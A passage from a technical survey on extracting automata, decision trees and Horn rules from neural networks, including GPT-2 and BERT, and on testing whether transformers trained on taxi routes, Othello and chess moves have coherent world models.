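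In another experiment, Carrasco and colleagues tested whether a PDFA can stand in for the constrained model. They had GPT-2 generate 10,000 numbers between 0 and 1, one digit at a time, and drew another 10,000 from a PDFA that had taken at most 30 seconds to learn. Three statistical tests of the numbers found no significant difference, with p-values from 0.49 to 0.86. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two sources were the same.)

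The fit was worse when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. The PDFA still matched the distribution of first digits (p = 0.76), whereas Outlines, a tool for constrained generation, did not (p = 3 × 10⁻³³). But when the researchers divided the numbers into 20 ranges instead of ten, the PDFA's p-value was also extremely small, so its numbers measurably differed from GPT-2's.

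These machines describe GPT-2 together with a guide, a sampling rule and a choice of tokens. The PDFA for digits can accurately describe how GPT-2 writes decimals when the guide allows nothing else, but it does not show when GPT-2 would write a number or what it would write without the guide.

### The TAYSIR competition

The TAYSIR competition, held in spring 2023, tested extraction methods on networks that the participants had not trained. Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks and selected 21 for the contest (*TAYSIR Competition*, 2023). Eleven classified strings and ten predicted the next symbol. More than 40 teams registered, but only seven submitted anything.

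The participants had full access to the networks and could submit any kind of model. Half of the score depended on how closely the submission matched the network, a quarter on its memory use and a quarter on its running time. Memory was a poor measure because even an empty program used about 120 megabytes, roughly as much as the leading entries.

For six of the classifiers, which had learned artificial regular languages, the top three entries all had error rates of 0.002% or less. One of these classifiers was a small transformer. The results were much worse for a network trained to distinguish enzymes from other proteins. Two of the top three entries and the organisers' baseline disagreed with the network on exactly the same share of proteins, 32.7%, which suggests that all three gave every protein the same answer. One of these two entries won the task because it was small and fast.

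The organisers used spectral extraction as the baseline for the networks that predicted symbols. Eyraud and colleagues write that the overall winners, Muškardin, Tappler and Aichernig, won every task in this track. In the published results, however, another team, neuralchecker, is ahead on a network trained on software data.

On nine of the ten tasks, the best entry reduced the baseline's squared error by about 70% or more. On the tenth, the reduction was 28%. That task used the track's only transformer, an eight-layer network trained on natural-language data with 33 symbols. All of the networks were weak predictors. Even the transformer, the best of them, predicted the next symbol correctly only 45% of the time.

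### How far the method has been taken

GPT-2, released in 2019, appears to be the largest general-purpose language model from which anyone has learned a PDFA by queries, and this was done only under narrow constraints. One obstacle is GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Finding where every token leads from each of 100 states would take about five million runs of the model, compared with 1,000 for a vocabulary of ten digits. Weiss and colleagues skip symbols with a probability below 1%, which leaves at most 100 per state but makes the PDFA unreliable after unusual words. Ordinary text is also likely to need far more than 100 states, since a name or a fact can matter many pages later.

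More recent work on querying language models has simplified the target. In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade (2026) learn a DFA for the strings that a model can produce when sampling drops unlikely tokens. They record which tokens the sampling rule allows at each step and ignore the probabilities. These sets of tokens can be compared exactly, without a tolerance, although a token near the cut-off can still fall on either side of it.

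The sets of allowed tokens provide information that generated strings alone can't. If a model generates only strings of 1s, its output is also consistent with a DFA that accepts all strings of 0s and 1s. The learner can rule out that DFA because 0 is never an allowed token. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning DFAs from random examples remains computationally hard even with this information. Learning becomes efficient if the learner can also have the model continue a chosen prefix, and the guarantee then covers strings of the kind the model generates.

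They tested the algorithm on transformers trained on eleven regular languages, not on large general-purpose models. It usually recovered the intended automaton. Where a transformer had learned its language imperfectly, as with parity, the extracted DFA helped identify strings on which the transformer and the language differed.

For today's large models, researchers have instead built automata from the behaviour of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a method that builds compact state machines from agents' logs in milliseconds by recording which step directly followed which. The machines help predict an agent's next step and whether it will fail. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Happe and colleagues (2026) use a language model to simplify agents' behaviour before learning an automaton of their strategies. These automata describe sequences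 of actions at a much coarser level than a PDFA, which gives a probability for every token.

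## Decision trees and if-then rules from classifiers and from BERT

Automata suit inputs that are strings, but many classifiers take a fixed list of features, such as a patient's age, sex and cholesterol level. Researchers usually extract decision trees or if-then rules from these classifiers. Both are easy to read, but they don't necessarily show how the network reaches its answers.

### Growing a tree with the network's help

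TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1996, builds a decision tree from the top down. It starts with a single leaf and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a leaf to expand. A leaf's score is the estimated share of inputs that reach it, multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
2. Generate artificial inputs that pass every test on the path to that leaf, and run the network on them.
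3. Replace the leaf with the test that best separates the network's different answers.
4. Query the network again about each new branch. If it is 95% certain that at least 95% of the inputs there get the same answer, the branch ends. Otherwise it becomes a candidate for expansion.

For example, a leaf that receives 40% of inputs and gets 10% of them wrong scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% and gets half of them wrong scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. The user sets a limit on the number of tests, which was 15 in the experiments.

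A test can combine several conditions and require only some of them, such as at least two of "over 60", "smoker" and "high blood pressure". An ordinary tree needs several tests to express this. Such combined tests suit neural networks, whose units add up evidence from many inputs.

TREPAN generates an input by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data. It can therefore produce combinations that rarely or never occur, such as a young patient with lab results typical of old age. The tree may use some of its 15 tests to describe how the network treats such cases.

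Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where gene copying begins), finding DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes. They compared its trees with those from C4.5, a standard algorithm that builds trees directly from the training data.

| Task | TREPAN tree agrees with network | Network is right | TREPAN tree is right | C4.5 tree is right |
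|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% |
| Promoters | 85.7% | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% |
| Protein coding | 92.4% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% |
| Congress | 95.9% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They also beat trees from an algorithm that uses the same kind of combined tests but doesn't query a network, so querying the network seems to help. For protein coding, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 tests and C4.5's averaged 155, though TREPAN's 10 tests contained 36 conditions.

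The promoter tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The three percentages imply that when the two disagreed, the tree was right about 40% of the time. Correcting the network in those cases raised the tree's accuracy but lowered its fidelity.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to calling such stand-ins explanations. A stand-in that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, and a user may not know which. She considers it a more important problem that a stand-in may give almost identical answers while using completely different features from the model's.

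Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce many of COMPAS's scores. She proposes calling models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions".

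A rule can agree with a network on most inputs while relying on a feature the network ignores. Suppose a network refuses a loan to anyone whose income is below some threshold, and that 90 of 100 applicants from the north of a city earn less than that, compared with 10 of 100 from the south. The rule "refuse applicants from the north" then agrees with the network on 180 of the 200 applicants, although the network doesn't use addresses. But if we change an applicant's address from north to south and leave the income alone, the rule's answer changes and the network's doesn't.

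A model depends on a feature if changing that feature can change the model's output. This is a property of the model's function, so two models that give the same output on every possible input must depend on the same features. A stand-in that uses the wrong features can therefore match the model only on a limited set of cases, such as a file of past applicants in which address and income go together. An algorithm that generates its own inputs can vary the two independently. TREPAN draws each feature separately, which produces unrealistic patients but is an advantage here.

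Queries can't settle every dispute of this kind. If a model doesn't take race as an input, nobody can vary race alone. The network could still estimate race from its inputs and use the estimate at an intermediate step, which even a complete table of its answers might not reveal.

Rudin also argues that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. An explanation that matched every output could replace the network as a predictor, but it need not equal the network's internal algorithm. For example, a minimal DFA can match a recurrent network on every string without sharing any of its intermediate steps.

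If many stand-ins fit a model about equally well, someone can choose the one that makes the model look best. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) built a tool that searches for rule lists that approximate an unfair model but look fair. On real datasets, it found lists that closely matched the model's predictions but were considerably less unfair than the model.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

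In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured whether language models that give similar answers also rely on the same parts of a text. They compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question, they recorded how strongly a model favoured one answer, then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change. Unlike an extracted tree, which is fitted to a network's outputs, these models were not trained to imitate each other, so each is a looser stand-in for the others.

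For the median pair of models, the squared correlation was 0.72 for the answers, 0.45 for the effects of removing sentences, and 0.17 for the effects of removing single words. Much of the agreement on answers comes from the models sorting the questions into the same two groups, so these results are weaker support for Rudin than they appear. Among questions whose correct answer is yes, the squared correlation was 0.50 for answers and 0.43 for removing sentences. Among the yes questions that both models answered correctly, it was 0.21 for answers and 0.56 for removing sentences, so the models were more alike in which sentences mattered than in how confident they were.

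The same study suggests that a stand-in is more trustworthy when a single sentence in the passage strongly supports the stand-in's own answer. In such cases, the open model Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing. In the other cases, it did so 47% of the time.

Fidelity can also be high when a stand-in misses what makes the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how well linear models reproduce the outputs of networks that predict numbers. Some had high fidelity but lost the networks' advantage over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. TREPAN's trees, in contrast, did better than trees trained on the data, so a stand-in for an accurate network can predict better or worse than the same kind of model trained directly on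 the data.

Rudin's critics mostly accept that stand-ins are approximate but argue that they can still be useful. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares them to idealised scientific models, which can improve understanding if people know where they depart from the truth. Some simplifications are still misleading, but *SIDEs* (2024) points out that inaccuracy alone isn't enough to identify them, because the ideal gas law is also inaccurate without being misleading. Users with query access can at least run both a tree and its network to look for inputs where their outputs differ.

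*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) defends such explanations on practical grounds, citing a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the AI's output came with a map of the image regions that influenced it. Such a map is not a stand-in model, and its usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful. The paper also mentions an experiment in which meaningless explanations produced about as much trust as real ones.

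Craven and Shavlik hoped that readable trees would also help scientists discover relationships in their data. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this requires more than fidelity, because even a perfectly faithful account of a perfectly accurate model describes only the model. A tree extracted from the promoter network could suggest a hypothesis about DNA, but biologists would need separate evidence, such as an experiment, to support it.

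### Horn rules and what they leave out

A Horn rule has the form "if all of these conditions are true, then this one conclusion is true". The conclusion can be a contradiction, written ⊥, which means the conditions never occur together. For example, the rule "nurse and male → ⊥" means no nurse is male.

We can represent an input as the set of variables that are true in it. If two sets satisfy a Horn rule, so does their intersection, the set of variables they share. For example, with the rule "a and b → c", if the intersection contains a and b, then both sets contain a and b, so both contain c, and so does the intersection. A list of Horn rules can describe a collection of sets if and only if the collection is closed under intersection, meaning that it contains the intersection of any two of its sets.

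This limit does not apply to networks. Suppose a network accepts an input when a or b is true. It accepts {a} and {b} but rejects their intersection, the empty set. Any list of Horn rules that allows every input the network accepts must also allow the empty set, so it allows all four possible inputs. The tightest Horn approximation of the network's function, called its Horn envelope, therefore contains no rules.

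An empty envelope can still have high fidelity. If a network requires at least one of ten variables to be true, its envelope has no rules but agrees with the network on 1,023 of the 1,024 inputs. An empty list is obviously uninformative, whereas the bracket grammars looked plausible even though they also left out behaviour that their form could not express.

Parity shows how misleading an envelope can be. Suppose a network accepts a string of ten bits when it has an even number of 1s, and treat each string as the set of positions that hold a 1. Most sets of odd size are intersections of even-sized sets, as {1} is of {1, 2} and {1, 3}, so the envelope accepts them too. The only exceptions are the ten sets with nine positions. The envelope therefore consists of ten rules, one for each bit, requiring that bit to be 1 if the other nine are. All ten rules are true of the network, but together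 they agree with it on only 51% of strings.

### Learning the envelope from queries

In 1992, Angluin and others published an efficient algorithm for learning Horn rules from membership and equivalence queries. It can run forever if the network's function is not Horn. Borchmann, Hanika and Obiedkov (2018), in *Probably approximately correct learning of Horn envelopes from queries*, explain that even a perfect Horn envelope fails the equivalence query, because the network still rejects some inputs that the envelope allows. They replace the membership queries with questions such as "does A imply B?", which a human expert might be able to answer but a neural network can't answer directly.

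*Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models* (Blum, Koudijs and colleagues, 2023) adapts the algorithm so that it keeps using the network's answers and always finishes. The algorithm keeps lists of accepted and rejected inputs. It intersects each new rejected input with earlier rejected inputs and queries the network about the results, to find smaller inputs that the network also rejects. For each rejected input, it then proposes the strongest Horn rule that excludes that input and is consistent with the accepted inputs so far.

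With "a or b" as the network's function, the algorithm starts with no rules and could proceed like this:

| Counterexample | Network's answer | Horn rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | no | Nothing is allowed |
| {a} | yes | a is always true |
| {b} | yes | None |

After the third counterexample, the rejected empty set is the intersection of two accepted sets, so no Horn rule can correctly exclude it. The 1992 algorithm might receive the empty set again and repeat the cycle. The new version sets the empty set aside and excludes it with the weakest rule that can do so, here "a or b". It has then found the network's exact function, but it omits this rule from the description it returns because the rule is not Horn.

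The algorithm makes on the order of v(r + k) equivalence queries, where v is the number of variables, r is the number of rules in the envelope, and k is the number of rejected inputs that the envelope wrongly allows. k is 1 for "a or b" and 502 for ten-bit parity. For parity, k roughly doubles with each additional bit, so the algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

Blum and colleagues prove that a general method for learning envelopes in polynomial time would also make it possible to learn formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which learning theorists consider a hard problem. A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is a set of statements, such as "a is true" or "b is false", and holds if at least one of them does. CNF formulas can express any yes-or-no function of true-or-false variables.

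For every variable a, the proof adds a variable a′ that stands for "not a". Every clause can then be rewritten as a Horn rule. For example, "a or b" becomes "a′ and b′ → ⊥". To make a and a′ opposites, the proof also adds two clauses for every variable: "a and a′ → ⊥", which is Horn, and "a or a′", which is not. The envelope of this larger formula loses the "a or a′" clauses but keeps enough to reconstruct the original CNF formula. A fast way to learn envelopes would therefore be a fast way to learn any CNF formula.

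The same construction shows that the choice of variables affects what an envelope can reveal. If the designer provides a variable for "not a" and another for "not b", then "a or b" appears as an ordinary Horn rule.

### From truth values to sentences with a missing pronoun

Blum and colleagues applied their approach to base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words. The experiment used 26 true-or-false variables: five periods of birth, nine places, ten occupations and two genders. At most one variable in each category could be true.

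A template turned the period, place and occupation into a sentence with a blank for the pronoun, such as "[blank] was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." The answer to a membership query was yes if the pronoun the model found more likely, "He" or "She", matched the gender in the input. The rule "nurse and male → ⊥" therefore means that the model never prefers "He" for a nurse.

The algorithm also needs phrases for missing information, because it intersects inputs. The intersection of a nurse born in Europe and a dancer born in Europe is a person born in Europe with a "not known occupation". The intersection of two people of different genders has no gender. If the researchers counted such inputs as mismatches, the target included the requirement "female or male", which no Horn rule can express. They treat this requirement as an assumption when they interpret the rules.

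They answered equivalence queries with random samples, stopped after 50, 100 or 200 of these queries, and repeated each extraction ten times. With 200, an average run took 12 to 16 hours, depending on the model.

The table translates the rules that appeared in at least seven of the ten runs with 200 equivalence queries into the pronoun each model preferred:

| Occupation | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large |
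|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priest, mathematician, footballer, banker | he | he | he | he |
| Nurse | she | she | she | she |
| Lawyer | he | he, except perhaps in Australia | he | he |
| Diplomat | he | he | he | he, except perhaps in Oceania |
| Dancer | she in Europe, North America and South America | she | she in Africa and Oceania | she |
| Singer | no frequent rule | she | he if born 1951–1970 | she if born 1951–1970 |
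| Fashion designer | he if born 1875–1951 | she, except perhaps if born before 1875 in the Americas | she in Australia | she |

The rules for the five occupations in the first two rows appeared in all ten runs for all four models. These rules do not show how strong a preference is. For one male nurse, born in Germany in 1905, the model gave "She" a probability of 79% and "He" 7%, but a slight preference for "She" would have produced the same rule.

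Stopping early can leave rules that are too broad. With 100 equivalence queries, seven of the ten runs on RoBERTa-large returned a rule that allows "He" for singers only if they were born before 1875. With 200 queries, the only frequent rule about singers was the narrower one in the table. A Horn rule holds only if something never happens, so one more sentence can refute it, whereas L* never has to withdraw a distinction between two states.

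The Horn form also makes small differences between models look large. BERT-large's single rule "lawyer and female → Australia" covers every place other than Australia. If the model had also preferred "She" for lawyers in Europe, the rule's conclusion would have to be "Australia or Europe", which the Horn form does not allow. The envelope would then need a separate rule for each of the seven remaining places.

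### How much depends on the variables and the template

Blum and colleagues asked whether occupation is linked to gender more often than to period or place, but their set-up partly determines the answer. One of the two pronouns always scores higher, so each sentence has one matching gender. A rule linking occupation to place without mentioning gender would therefore exclude some matching input, and the algorithm would have to reject the rule once it saw that input. The experiment can show that period and place rarely affect the pronoun, but not that they have little connection with occupation in the model.

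The researchers also chose the ten occupations because an earlier test had found clear gender bias in them. The rules confirm that bias, as the researchers say, but provide little evidence of how common it is across occupations.

The extracted rules depend on which variables are included. In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024), Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues extracted decision trees from the same four models, using the same template but only eight occupations. In their list of common rules, "nurse → female" accounts for half of the total, followed by male rules for industrialists, footballers and boxers. Priests and bankers do not appear because the eight occupations did not include them. The two studies agree about nurses and footballers, which suggests that those results don't depend on the extraction method.

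Ozaki and colleagues also wanted a guarantee of fidelity, which Blum and colleagues could not give because they capped the number of equivalence queries. They calculated how many random sentences a tree must fit, with a limited number of errors, to have at least a 90% chance of agreeing with the model on 80% of sentences. The required number ranged from 124 to 546, depending on the tree's size and the number of errors allowed. But the template can produce only 360 sentences with these variables, so some samples were larger than the whole set. Running the model on all 360 would have measured the fidelity exactly.

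The same is true of the Horn experiment. With six options for the period, ten for the place and eleven for the occupation, including the unknown ones, there are only 660 possible sentences. Ozaki and colleagues needed less than nine minutes to label even their slowest training sets, so they could easily have built a complete table for each model and used it to answer every equivalence query without sampling. The algorithm would be more useful with many more variables. Three further categories with ten options each would give 660,000 sentences.

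Restricting inputs to realistic ones also matters for measuring fidelity. The 26 variables have about 67 million combinations of truth values, and only 660 describe a person whose gender matches the model's pronoun. If every other combination counts as rejected, a single rule that rejects everything agrees with the target on more than 99.99% of all combinations. Borchmann and colleagues warn about such trivial approximations and propose a stricter measure, which compares the conclusions that follow from two sets of rules given the same facts. Blum and colleagues largely avoid the problem by sampling only inputs with at most one option per category.

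Neither study varied the wording of its template. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing a template's tense changed the link between gender and occupation. Their own template produces odd sentences, in which someone who "was born before 1875" also "is a nurse". Some of the places also overlap. Europe and Asia appear beside Eurasia, so a rule about Europe or Asia need not hold for Eurasia, or the reverse. Adding a variable for "is" or "was" would only double the number of sentences to 1,320, and the extraction would then show which rules hold in both tenses.

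## The street map implied by a navigation model

Turn-by-turn directions for a taxi ride form a string, and a street map determines which strings a taxi could follow. The map is therefore an automaton whose transitions are streets. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on such strings and tested whether the models' predictions fit the map. They already had the correct automaton for comparison, so they didn't need to extract one.

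### Manhattan as an automaton

The map covers Manhattan and has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, counting each direction of a two-way street separately. Each string lists the origin and destination, then compass directions such as N or SW, and finally a symbol for the end of the ride. No intersection has two exits in the same direction, so the directions determine the taxi's location at every step. A ride may end only at its destination, so a state must specify both the taxi's location and its destination, which gives about 21 million states.

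Vafa and colleagues built three sets of training routes. Two used the start and end points of real taxi rides. One of these contained 2.9 million shortest paths. The other contained 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, which are the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitate traffic. The third set contained 91 million random walks, in which the taxi takes a random street at each intersection and its stopping point counts as the destination.

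The researchers trained a separate model on each set. The models used the GPT-2 architecture and had up to 1.5 billion parameters. For origin and destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest path 97% of the time.

### What a legal next move shows

A common test of such a model checks whether its most likely next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a simplified version of Connect-4 to show that passing this test proves little. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that hold n discs each, and they play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The state is the number of discs in each column, and a move is legal if its column isn't full.

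A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board. Yet when n is 1,000, its next move is legal in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

The test fails because different states often allow the same next moves. Suppose two boards are the same except that column 1 has room for three more discs on one and four on the other. Both allow one, two or three more discs in that column, so only a sequence that puts four discs there tells the boards apart. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, every pair of states in a minimal automaton has a sequence that tells them apart, but it may be much longer than one move.

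### Two routes to the same place

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. Their compression test picks a state and two routes of equal length that lead to it. The model generates 30 continuations after one route, using only symbols to which it gives a probability above 1%. The researchers then check whether the model also gives every symbol in those continuations a probability above 1% after the other route. The pair fails if any symbol falls below that threshold. Compression precision is the share of pairs that pass.

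The distinction test uses routes to two different states, where some continuations are possible from one state but not the other. Recall measures how many of these real differences the model's predictions reproduce, and precision measures how many of the differences in its predictions are real. A model needs to do well on both the compression and distinction tests. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board would have perfect compression, since it allows the same continuations after every sequence, but its distinction recall would be zero.

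| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe reads location | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The scores for legal turns are rounded, and no model was perfect. The random-walk model almost always distinguished routes to different states, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same state alike. When the researchers compared only the next symbol after each route, it passed every time, so the disagreements came later in the continuations.

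A score of 0.50 may be less bad than it sounds, because the test is strict. Thirty continuations of 50 turns each make 1,500 checks per pair. If each check failed independently with a probability of only 1 in 2,200, about half of the pairs would fail. Still, if L* ran on this model with the same 1% rule, these failures could cause it to split a single intersection into many states.

Vafa and colleagues also tested two existing transformers that predict moves in the board game Othello. Both had done well at predicting legal moves and on probes for the board state. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. As with the Manhattan models, random data produced the more consistent model, perhaps because it covers states that sensible players and drivers avoid.

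### How much depends on the threshold

Whether a model "allows" a turn depends on the cut-off. Vafa and colleagues repeated the tests with other cut-offs on smaller samples, with these results for the random-walk model:

| Minimum probability | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
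| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues consider their conclusion stable because no cut-off gives high scores on all three measures. No cut-off gives perfect scores, but at 0.01% the model comes fairly close. The claim that it fails half of the time applies to the model combined with the 1% cut-off. The models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths have low distinction scores at every cut-off, so the case against them is much stronger.

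In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call the threshold ad hoc and propose a test without one. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and had each model play its most likely move against an opponent program. The program looks for the legal move that leads the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. The models trained on the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games, but against this opponent, a model trained on ten million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games.

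A model trained on 16 million human games seemed more robust, failing in only about 39% of games, but this rose to 86% when the games began with 60 random legal moves. An illegal move is an error under any threshold, so this test is a good way to prove that a model doesn't follow the rules. But it can't replace the compression test, because a model could always play legally and still treat two move sequences that reach the same position differently.

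### Drawing the map

To make the errors visible, Vafa and colleagues drew a map from the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections. They started with every intersection in its true position and no streets. An algorithm then followed each route turn by turn, adding the real street if there was one in the required direction. Otherwise, it added a false street to whichever nearby intersection let the route continue for the most steps. No intersection could have more than four exits, and no street could be longer than half a mile.

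These rules favour the model, since they add real streets wherever possible. The finished map still had streets labelled northwest that led east, and others that would need flyovers to cross neighbouring streets. Changing the limits on exits and distance, or choosing origins and destinations as in the training data, also gave incoherent maps.

About 20% of the model's routes in this exercise were invalid, so the researchers checked whether random mistakes at the same rate would produce an equally bad map. They took valid routes and changed a direction at random in the same share of them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the model's map was. They concluded that the model's invalid routes were not just "transcription errors" made while following a correct map.

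This control rules out only random misprints, which leave the rest of the route consistent with the taxi's true position. But a driver with a perfect map can also be wrong about where they are. Their next several turns may then all fit the wrong place, and the algorithm would join the two places with a false street. A bad drawing could therefore occur even when the map is good.

The drawing also depends on knowing the real map. The researchers needed it to place the intersections and, for the compression test, to choose two routes that end at the same intersection. Their methods can show that a model departs from a known structure, whereas L* can build an automaton that nobody had in advance.

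### Detours

Vafa and colleagues next tested whether these errors matter in practice. While a model was generating a route, they sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one, always leaving some way to reach the destination. The table gives the share of valid routes for the random-walk model.

| Share of turns replaced | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a random legal turn | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
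| With the legal turn the model finds least likely | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

Replacing 1% of turns reduced the other two models' share of valid routes to between 52% and 69%, and replacing 10% reduced it to less than 10%. The models' order of robustness matches their order on the compression and distinction scores. The random-walk model performed well even when half of its turns were replaced at random, which is hard to reconcile with the tangled map drawn from its routes.

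### A readable location and an unreliable driver

A probe recovered the current location from the random-walk model's activations with 99% accuracy, yet the model's predictions did not consistently fit that location. The model might not use the location its activations encode. It might use the location along with other details of the route, so that two routes to the same place still lead to different predictions. Or the activations might encode the correct location when the test begins but not later.

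A probe can succeed in all three cases. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore sets a higher standard for saying that a network uses a world model. The network's computation has to pass through a representation of the world, and this must not follow trivially from the data or the task.

Balogh and Jelasity found evidence for the first possibility in chess. They trained probes to read the piece on each square from the last layer. In one set of games, 86% of the illegal moves made by the model trained on ten million random games were also illegal on the board the probes read. The activations contained enough information to rule out these moves, but the model made them anyway. The researchers conclude that the board has little causal role in most of their models. But they looked only at the last layer, so an earlier layer could still hold a board that the model uses.

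Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model that Vafa and colleagues had tested. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which gave a direction in activation space representing that intersection. By comparing new activations with these directions at layer 18 of 48, they could identify 99.6% of intersections at least 90% of the time.

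The researchers then tested whether the model uses this information. For a taxi one move from its goal, they subtracted the direction representing its current intersection from the model's activations and added the direction for another intersection that was also one move from the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would reach the goal from the substituted intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used directions for random intersections. The activations also contain information about the streets. Simple probes trained on them predicted where a legal turn would lead with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

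The random-walk model therefore has a detailed map and uses it. Beckmann and colleagues trace its errors to overlap between the directions that represent intersections, since the directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions. When the signal for the true location weakens, the signal for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may choose a turn that is legal only there.

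The signal is weakest when the taxi has already made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its goal. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data. Beckmann and colleagues found that they made up 5.4% of the steps on routes like those used to draw the map, because the typical distance between origin and destination there is 32 moves, compared with nine in training. These situations accounted for 57% of the rides on such routes that ended in an illegal move. This supports the explanation that the model has learned a good map but loses track of the taxi's position on it.

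The compression score seems to depend heavily on how difficult the rest of the ride is, and much less on whether the model represents two routes as having reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes. The model had the correct location at the end of both routes in every pair, yet 94 pairs failed the compression test. They then kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. Compression was 0.98 for destinations one to four moves away and 0.17 for destinations more than 60 moves away.

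Losing its place may not account for all of the model's failures. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct location after every move, compression improved from 0.52 to 0.69, and success on the hardest detour test rose from 63% to 72%. Many failures remained, so either the repair was incomplete or something else is also wrong.

The explanation doesn't apply to the other two models. With the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in the model trained on shortest paths and 17% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths, whereas the earlier probes were 91% and 92% accurate. The methods differ, since a trained probe can pick out useful combinations of activations that a comparison with averages misses. But low compression scores accompanied a poor internal map in these two models and a good one in the random-walk model,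 so we can't tell from the score alone which kind of map a model has.

Vafa and colleagues define recovery by a model's outputs, so a model recovers the automaton if it allows exactly the strings that the automaton accepts. The random-walk model fails by this definition, regardless of what is inside it, and their finding that its answers are inconsistent with the map stands. The tangled drawing summarizes those answers and should not be treated as a picture of the map inside the network.

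### Longer training and newer models

The random-walk model had seen its training data only once. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the same data for six passes because performance had not levelled off after one. An ordinary transformer reached a compression score of 0.65. A transformer also trained to predict its own next hidden state from the current one and the next symbol scored 0.71, and with frequent random detours, 95% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for the ordinary transformer. The map drawn from its routes had fewer false streets, and most of those that remained were local.

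One of the alternatives Beckmann and colleagues tried had a compression score of 0.32 but still produced valid routes 87% of the time with detours, slightly more than the ordinary transformer. A lower compression score therefore doesn't always mean a more fragile model. They also measured a smaller benefit from the new objective, with compression scores of 0.52 and 0.56 for the two kinds of training.

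The 2024 study also tested language models on a puzzle about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. Qwen 1.5 110B had the best score, 0.53, although the paper's text puts every model below 40%. These scores are mainly of historical interest, since all the models are several generations old.

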